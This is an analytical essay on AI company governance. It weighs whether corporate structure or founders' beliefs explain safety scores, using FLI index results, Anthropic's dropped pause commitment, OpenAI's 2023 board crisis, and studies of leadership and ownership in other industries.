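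Meta had also begun to answer the survey. Its score for the quality of its whistleblowing policy rose from 2.2 to 4.7 out of 10, partly because FLI could now see details that Meta hadn't published. Wang may have wanted Meta to answer, or its policy staff may have decided that not answering was lowering its scores.

Legal deadlines are another possible cause. Meta told FLI that it was developing a way for employees to report, anonymously if they wish, breaches of its safety framework or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 uses the same phrase and requires large developers to have an anonymous channel for such reports, so Meta would have needed one whoever led its AI work. Under Meta's plan, though, the reports go to its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk, so its new AI leadership will receive them.

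The law can't fully explain Meta's progress, because xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI faced similar deadlines. xAI's and Google DeepMind's grades for their frameworks fell, and OpenAI's stayed the same. Meta's rose from a D+ to a C-, which adds about 0.07 to the overall score. Reviewers liked the new framework's analysis of how a model could cause serious harm. They were less impressed that it keeps some thresholds secret, covers a narrower range of risks and gives the board no power over releases.

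Meta's retreat from open weights probably helped its scores less than one might expect. FLI had advised Meta in December 2025 to be more cautious about releasing weights, and by the next edition Meta's best model was closed. Its grade in Current Harms still fell from a D+ to a D-, even though that domain counts protection against fine-tuning. Reviewers pointed to Meta's record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding, and to its sexual companion chatbots. The new indicator on incidents gave that record more weight, so any benefit from closing the model is hard to see.

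Subtracting all of these explanations from Meta's rise could understate Wang's effect, because a leader who worries about catastrophic risk might push for a better framework, more disclosure and closed weights. But Meta also had legal and commercial reasons for each of these changes, and Zuckerberg, who could have blocked any of them, was in charge throughout. The evidence moderately favours the belief hypothesis. It counts more clearly against the idea that a company needs a new legal form to improve, since Meta's score has doubled since 2024 under the same founder's control. At 1.32, the score is still well below Google DeepMind's.

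### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic kept its charter, trust and chief executive but dropped its pause commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on February 24, 2026. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI describe two other retreats. Anthropic now treats security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model only as a recommendation for the whole industry. It also no longer promises a written case that the risks are acceptable once a model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Its existing safeguards remain in place.

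Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every leading developer does. If Anthropic paused development to build safeguards and its rivals didn't, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also argues that, because crossing a danger threshold could halt its work for months, the old policy gave managers a reason to conclude that a model testing close to the threshold fell just short.

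In place of the promise, Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. It also publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including those used only inside the company if they could pose significant extra risk. Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

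Critics object that a pause would have sent a much stronger signal than a report. A company that stops work and loses money shows that it takes the danger seriously and might push governments to act, while one that reports an unacceptable risk and releases the model anyway will probably get less attention. They also complain that Anthropic let people think the promise was firmer than it was. The second version of the policy had already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent protection.

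Williams and Freund add that Anthropic could have kept some easier promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases its most capable models. They argue that if the problem is that no company can safely stop alone, Anthropic should also campaign harder for regulation that binds every company. Anthropic still mostly assesses its own risks, because outsiders have to review its risk reports only in narrow circumstances.

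Even so, they mildly favour the change, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and think it better to admit this than to keep a promise it wouldn't honour. That is a reasonable defence of the new policy, but it casts doubt on the old one and on any credit graders had given Anthropic for it. FLI's reviewers were more critical, describing the industry's retreat as a "moving goalpost", and FLI's first recommendation to Anthropic is now to restore the pause commitment.

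Anthropic's score barely changed, from 2.67 to 2.66, and its grade for Safety Frameworks rose from a C+ to a B-. Changes to the index may partly explain this. FLI's first edition had eight indicators on safety frameworks, including one on conditional pauses. The current edition has four broader indicators, none specifically on pausing. Reviewers praised the new policy for its detailed definitions, threat analysis and provision for outside checks, and these strengths evidently outweighed the loss of the promise to pause. Anthropic's grade for Risk Assessment fell from a B to a C+, but gains in four other domains almost offset the effect on its total score.

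Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their promises, but Anthropic's and Meta's framework grades rose, OpenAI's stayed the same and Google DeepMind's fell. The companies didn't all weaken their promises in the same months, but the grades are a poor record of whether a company has kept its promise to stop.

These retreats are more informative about conduct than the scores. Under the form hypothesis, a legal mission can protect a company from the pressure of a race, yet two mission-bound companies and two founder-controlled ones retreated under what looks like the same pressure. Anthropic's defenders could reply that staying near the front of the race serves its mission, and PBC law allows directors to take that view. But if the mission can justify both making the promise and dropping it, the legal form had little effect on the decision.

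Leaders' beliefs don't predict the retreats much better. Amodei's company weakened its promise even as his warnings became more severe, and Zuckerberg's company made a similar change, though he has never sounded as worried. Competition is the simpler explanation, because it affects all four companies whatever their form or leaders' beliefs. Axios concludes from FLI's findings that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have put anything durable in its place.

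Anthropic's new policy does give its legal structure one more role. If the company justifies a release partly on the ground that the model adds little to the danger rivals' models already pose, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. If the trust refused and Anthropic held back the model, that would be much better evidence for the form hypothesis than anything in the four editions of the index.

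## Whether founders' beliefs choose the corporate form

Anthropic's founders chose its legal form, helped pick its first trustees and still run the company. If they are careful people, they might have been just as careful running an ordinary corporation. In that case, the charter reflects the founders' beliefs, and copying it elsewhere would do little for safety.

### Three ways belief and form can go together

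Founders who choose a mission-bound corporate form may already differ from those who don't, which creates a selection problem. Suppose 20 people each found an AI company, and ten of them fear catastrophe. Eight of those ten choose a mission-bound form, as does one of the other ten. Suppose also that companies score 2.5 on safety if their founder fears catastrophe and 1.0 if not, whatever their form. The nine mission-bound companies would average 2.33 and the eleven ordinary ones 1.27. A researcher who saw only forms and scores would attribute the difference of more than a point to corporate form, although form had no effect.

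A founder's belief can also act through the corporate form. For example, a worried founder might set up a trust, which appoints a director who knows about biological weapons, and that director might insist on two more months of tests. The founder's belief led to the tests, but they would not have happened without the trust. Statisticians call this mediation. In a table of scores it looks the same as selection, because worried founders, charters and good grades occur together in both cases.

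A founder may also want a corporate form that preserves a belief after they leave or change their mind. Anthropic has planned for this. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once most of the founders have left and their special voting share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder. Even if the trust's share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit.

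The three accounts make different predictions about what happens when leader and structure come apart.

| Account | A worried leader loses the structure | A worried leader leaves, but the structure stays |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Conduct stays the same | Conduct follows the successor's beliefs |
| Channel | Conduct gets worse | Conduct depends on whether anyone uses the structure |
| Preservation | Little changes at first | Conduct stays the same |

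Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet passed from its founders to a successor for good, so their scores are no test of the last column. Inflection AI, a smaller public benefit corporation, replaced a founder as chief executive in March 2024, when Mustafa Suleyman left for Microsoft and Sean White took over. But FLI hasn't scored Inflection in any edition of its index.

### How founders actually chose

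Founders who feared catastrophe didn't all choose the same corporate form. Musk and Altman both feared AI when they co-founded OpenAI, but in 2017 they fought over who should control a planned for-profit subsidiary. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk insisted on complete control. Musk said he wanted it only at the start but wouldn't sign a contract saying so. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that the founders didn't think any one person should control artificial general intelligence, "no matter how good their intents are".

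Altman gave this account while defending himself against Musk's lawsuit, so it may be biased in his favour, but it fits what Musk built later. If it is right, founders choose a mission-bound form because they distrust any single person's judgement, including their own, and a leader can be very afraid of AI without that distrust.

Money matters too. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019 because it expected to need billions of dollars, which donors were unlikely to give.

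Google DeepMind's founders come closest to having wanted a protective structure and failed to get one. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), they spent years asking for a legal structure like a nonprofit's, and Google ended the talks in 2021. Google DeepMind scored 0.27 lower than OpenAI and 0.65 lower than Anthropic in the July 2026 index. If the three companies were otherwise alike, those gaps would estimate the effect of corporate form among founders who wanted roughly the same thing. But the companies differ in other ways, and Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, chose to sell to Google in 2014. Still, this seems a better comparison than one between Anthropic and a company whose founder never asked for a protective structure.

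### Why conflicts are the informative cases

A board and a chief executive have to disagree before an outsider can see which of them decides, because the outcome fits either hypothesis when they want the same thing.

Public conflicts are an incomplete record, however. If Amodei dropped a plan because he expected the trust's directors to object, the structure would have worked and nobody outside the company would know. Most disputes that become public are ones both sides thought they could win. A board with no public disputes may therefore be weak, or so strong that managers don't test it.

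### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

Six people sat on the nonprofit's board in November 2023: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Three other directors had left that year without replacements, so four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat.

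Much of the evidence about the directors' reasons comes from the spring 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. Toner testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. McCauley said that directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, and Piedmont Exedra reports growing doubts about whether the nonprofit was meaningfully overseeing the business.

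Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reports that Murati did not believe this was true.

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He compiled a 52-page document at the board's request, and he told the court it described a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Altman testified that he was honest and trustworthy. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict didn't settle whose account was right.

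On Friday, November 17, the board dismissed Altman with a few minutes' warning and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Brockman as chairman, and he and three senior researchers resigned from the company the same day. Murati became interim chief executive.

By Saturday investors were pressing for Altman's return. The directors agreed in principle to resign but let the deadline pass. On Sunday Altman came to the office to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati was trying to bring Altman back, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch.

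The directors also asked Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI, and Amodei declined. The directors had used the structure to remove one leader and immediately looked for another whose judgement they trusted, which suggests they didn't expect the structure to keep OpenAI safe by itself.

On Monday Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research unit, and 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed, and Ortutay and O'Brien report that he later said he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. Late Tuesday the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, though not yet as a director. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

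The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's removal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a short summary of the findings in March 2024. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the board had removed him because of a loss of trust, not worries about product safety or the pace of development. Altman then rejoined the board.

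That finding seems to conflict with reports that safety was part of the reason. Both could be true if the directors thought they couldn't oversee Altman at all. A director who can't rely on the chief executive's account of a safety review can't judge whether the next model is safe, even if no particular model has caused alarm. Some caution about WilmerHale's conclusions is also warranted, because the firm was working for a board that had already taken Altman back.

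The nonprofit's legal power was real, since nobody went to court to reverse the dismissal. The board lost because it depended on people it didn't control. Microsoft supplied the computing power and could offer the staff jobs. The staff also had money at stake because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), Murati said at a conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't acted quickly to bring Altman back.

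The board's defeat is weak evidence that leaders prevail over corporate structures, because the directors made their own position worse. WilmerHale found that they had moved hastily, had warned none of the important stakeholders and had not expected to destabilise the company. A board that had lined up a successor and explained its decision to the staff might have won. The outcome is also weak evidence for the belief hypothesis. It shows that Altman had more power than his board, but not whether his beliefs made OpenAI safer or less safe.

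### Other recorded uses of power

The Anthropic trust's main recorded acts are appointments. According to loops, its directors in October 2026 were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan of Novartis. Liddell and Narasimhan also make up the board's safety and risk committee. No public record shows the trust removing a director or its directors blocking a release.

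When Anthropic retreated from its pause commitment in February 2026, its board and trust had an obvious chance to resist, because the policy then in force required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust. No objection from either has become public. The trustees may have agreed with the change, as GovAI's reviewers mildly did.

The trust's independence is also hard to judge. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive. A trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason not to annoy its managers, even if there is nothing improper in taking one. The law scholar Kevin Frazier says in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that choosing five such people is "a gamble of sorts on the character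 of those individuals". If he is right, the trust makes the trustees' beliefs matter in place of the chief executive's.

At OpenAI, the Foundation's safety committee has had express authority to halt releases since October 2025, and no halt has become public. Stokel-Walker reports that under the company's own framework, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The clearest use of the Foundation's power so far is the appointment of Paul Christiano in September 2026. He can observe the business's board but will not vote on it. His appointment put someone with strong beliefs about catastrophe into the structure, so if the committee became stricter afterwards, the corporate form and his beliefs would each partly explain the change.

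Meta's independent directors have a longer record, and it isn't encouraging. In 2016 three of them negotiated and approved a plan for new non-voting shares, which would have let Zuckerberg give away most of his stake and keep control. Shareholders sued, and court filings showed that one of the three, Marc Andreessen, had been texting Zuckerberg advice during the negotiations. The company dropped the plan in September 2017, days before a trial. The prospect of that trial stopped Zuckerberg, but the dispute concerned shareholders' rights, which Delaware judges protect far more readily than they protect the public from a dangerous product.

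### What other industries show about leaders

Economists can separate the effects of leaders and structures better in industries with thousands of companies than anyone can with nine. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed about 500 top managers who had each worked for at least two large American companies. If a manager makes many acquisitions at both companies, the habit probably belongs to the manager. Bertrand and Schoar first explained companies' decisions and results using each company's permanent characteristics, its finances and the year. Adding the managers' identities raised the share of variation they could explain from 25% to 36% for the number of acquisitions, and from 72% to 77% for return on assets.

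Managers therefore matter, though they affect profitability much less than the company does. The result applies to safety at AI companies only if managers have at least as much discretion over safety decisions as over acquisitions, which seems likely, and if founders have at least as much influence as hired managers, which seems even more likely.

The larger problem is that companies choose their managers. A board that wants to expand will hire someone known for buying companies, so some of what looks like a leader's effect may be the board's. In *Managers with and without Style*, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) looked at chief executives who left for reasons such as death, illness or ordinary retirement. Company policy changed no more than usual after those departures, but it changed more when the board had probably wanted a new direction. This problem arises only where a board is free to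 choose the leader, so it might apply to OpenAI or Anthropic after their founders leave, but not to Meta or xAI now.

Research on chief executives' politics tests the belief hypothesis more directly, because it measures what leaders think separately from what their companies do. In *Are Red or Blue Companies More Likely to Go Green?*, Di Giuli and Kostovetsky (2014) used political donations to classify founders, chief executives and directors. They found that companies led by Democrats had higher ratings for social responsibility. They estimated that Democratic-leaning companies spent $20 million more on social responsibility, or roughly 10% of net income, and found no evidence that the companies recovered this money through higher sales.

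In *Political Ideologies of CEOs*, Chin, Hambrick and Treviño (2013) studied 249 chief executives and found that their politics were linked to their companies' social responsibility, more strongly where the chief executive had more power. If fear of catastrophe worked like political ideology, Musk's company should be among the safest. It isn't, so either the analogy fails or his other beliefs outweigh his fear. Both results also depend on social responsibility ratings, which often differ for the same company.

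*Shaped by Their Daughters* (Cronqvist and Yu, 2017) avoids the selection problem by looking at whether chief executives had daughters. Having a daughter may change a parent's outlook, but nobody chooses a company's charter according to the sex of its chief executive's children. Companies whose chief executives had a daughter scored about 9% higher on social responsibility than the median company. The effect was strongest for diversity, where the link to daughters is easiest to see. A similar study of AI companies would need an event that made some leaders more worried than others for reasons unrelated to their companies, such as a frightening private demonstration that only some of them attended.

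### What other industries show about structure

Customers of nursing homes, like those of AI companies, can't easily judge quality, so an owner can lower it without losing business. *Quality of Care in For-Profit and Not-for-Profit Nursing Homes* (Comondore et al., 2009) reviewed 82 studies. In 40 of them, all statistically significant comparisons favoured nonprofit homes, and in three, all favoured for-profit homes. The remaining studies had mixed results or found no clear difference.

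A nonprofit nursing home may attract managers who care more about residents, so these comparisons have the same selection problem as AI ratings. A better design is to follow patients when ownership changes. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) studied more than 1,600 American homes that private equity firms had bought. To avoid comparing sicker patients with healthier ones, they used each patient's distance from each home, which affects where people go but not how ill they are. Going to a home owned by private equity raised the chance of dying by about 11%.

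This is strong evidence that owners' incentives can harm people whom customers and regulators fail to protect. It would apply to AI companies only if a mission-bound form weakened the profit motive as much as nonprofit status does. A nonprofit nursing home can't pay profits to anyone, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI both have investors who expect enormous returns. The result is arguably a better guide to what OpenAI would have risked by ending nonprofit control than to what a public benefit corporation (PBC) gains from its charter.

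The evidence from hospitals is less favourable. Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014), in *Association Between Hospital Conversions to For-Profit Status and Clinical and Economic Outcomes*, compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit with 631 similar hospitals that didn't. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and 0.4 points at the others, but changes in patients' death rates did not differ between the two groups. In *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, Duggan (2000) examined a Californian programme that suddenly made poor patients profitable to treat. Private nonprofit hospitals pursued the money as readily as for-profit ones, and mostly added it to their financial assets.

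Hospitals answer to licensing bodies, insurers and doctors with their own professional standards, all of which limit what an owner can change. The hospital results apply to AI only if outside rules have a similar levelling effect on AI companies, which they don't yet. Duggan's finding requires only that a nonprofit's managers respond to a large reward, and AI companies face some of the largest rewards in business history.

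There is little evidence on benefit corporations themselves. Most state laws require them to publish a report on their public benefit, but Murray (2015) found in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* that fewer than 10% of those he checked, mostly tiny businesses under little outside scrutiny, had done so. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* covers five goals, beginning with solving the technical problems of AI safety, and includes a commentary by the trust. The company assesses its own progress, so the report is better evidence that Anthropic takes reporting seriously than that being a benefit corporation changes its decisions.

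Dual-class shares illustrate how corporate form and founders' beliefs might combine. In *Extreme Governance*, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) studied American companies with two classes of stock. Insiders held about 60% of the votes and 40% of the financial rights on average, and companies were worth less where insiders had more of the votes. The usual explanation is that insiders with secure control pursue what they want at other shareholders' expense. Share prices don't measure safety. But if this explanation is right and AI founders behave similarly, founder control should make a company safer when the founder worries about safety and less safe when the founder is indifferent to it. An average over all founder-controlled companies would then hide both effects.

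Foundation ownership is the closest match to OpenAI's arrangement, and it is common in Denmark. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies borrow less, replace managers less often and survive longer than other companies. Danish estimates put a foundation-owned company's chance of lasting 40 years at about 60%, against about 10% for other companies. Some of that gap must come from selection, because founders seldom give a failing company to a foundation.

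These foundations do use their power. In October 2025 the chairman and six other directors of the drug maker Novo Nordisk said they would leave after a dispute with the foundation that holds about 77% of its votes. The dispute was over the board's response to a weakening business. For the Danish evidence to support the form hypothesis, a foundation would have to intervene as firmly when the business is doing well and the danger falls on outsiders. Patience would also have to make the company safer, but a patient owner might still race if it thought losing would end the company.

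### The case for structure and the case for leadership

OpenAI's abandoned plan to end nonprofit control is better evidence that corporate structure matters than anything that happened in 2023. OpenAI proposed the plan, investors wanted it, and the board was by then friendly to Altman. The nonprofit nevertheless kept control, because charity law gave two attorneys general the right to object. If OpenAI had started as an ordinary corporation, the attorneys general would have had no nonprofit control to defend. The structure outlasted the directors who first tried to use it, as it was meant to, because the people enforcing it didn't work at OpenAI, own its shares or need its computing power.

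Critics can reply that the structure has so far preserved only itself, since outsiders haven't seen the Foundation use its powers against management. Supporters can fairly answer that these powers are for emergencies and that one year is a short time, but they are asking people to trust in a benefit nobody has yet observed.

Anthropic's origin supports the case for leaders' beliefs. Its seven founders left OpenAI, which already had a nonprofit in control and a charter about benefiting humanity. They evidently thought these weren't enough. They wrote a new charter, helped choose the people who would supervise them and built a company that now outscores OpenAI on safety. On this view, founders choose the structure and fill it with people they trust. If the board then removes a leader, as OpenAI's did, the staff may follow the leader anyway.

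Yet the founders' own conduct is evidence against the strong version of this argument. If they had thought good leaders were sufficient, they would have had little reason to give a trust the power to dismiss them. They may have done it for show, but they gave up a majority of the board, and their lawyers worked carefully on what should happen after they leave. Leadership is also a weaker guide to the future than to the past, because leaders' beliefs protect the public only while the leaders keep both those beliefs and their jobs. Altman reversed his public position on regulation within two years, and Musk dropped xAI's benefit status about a year after adopting it.
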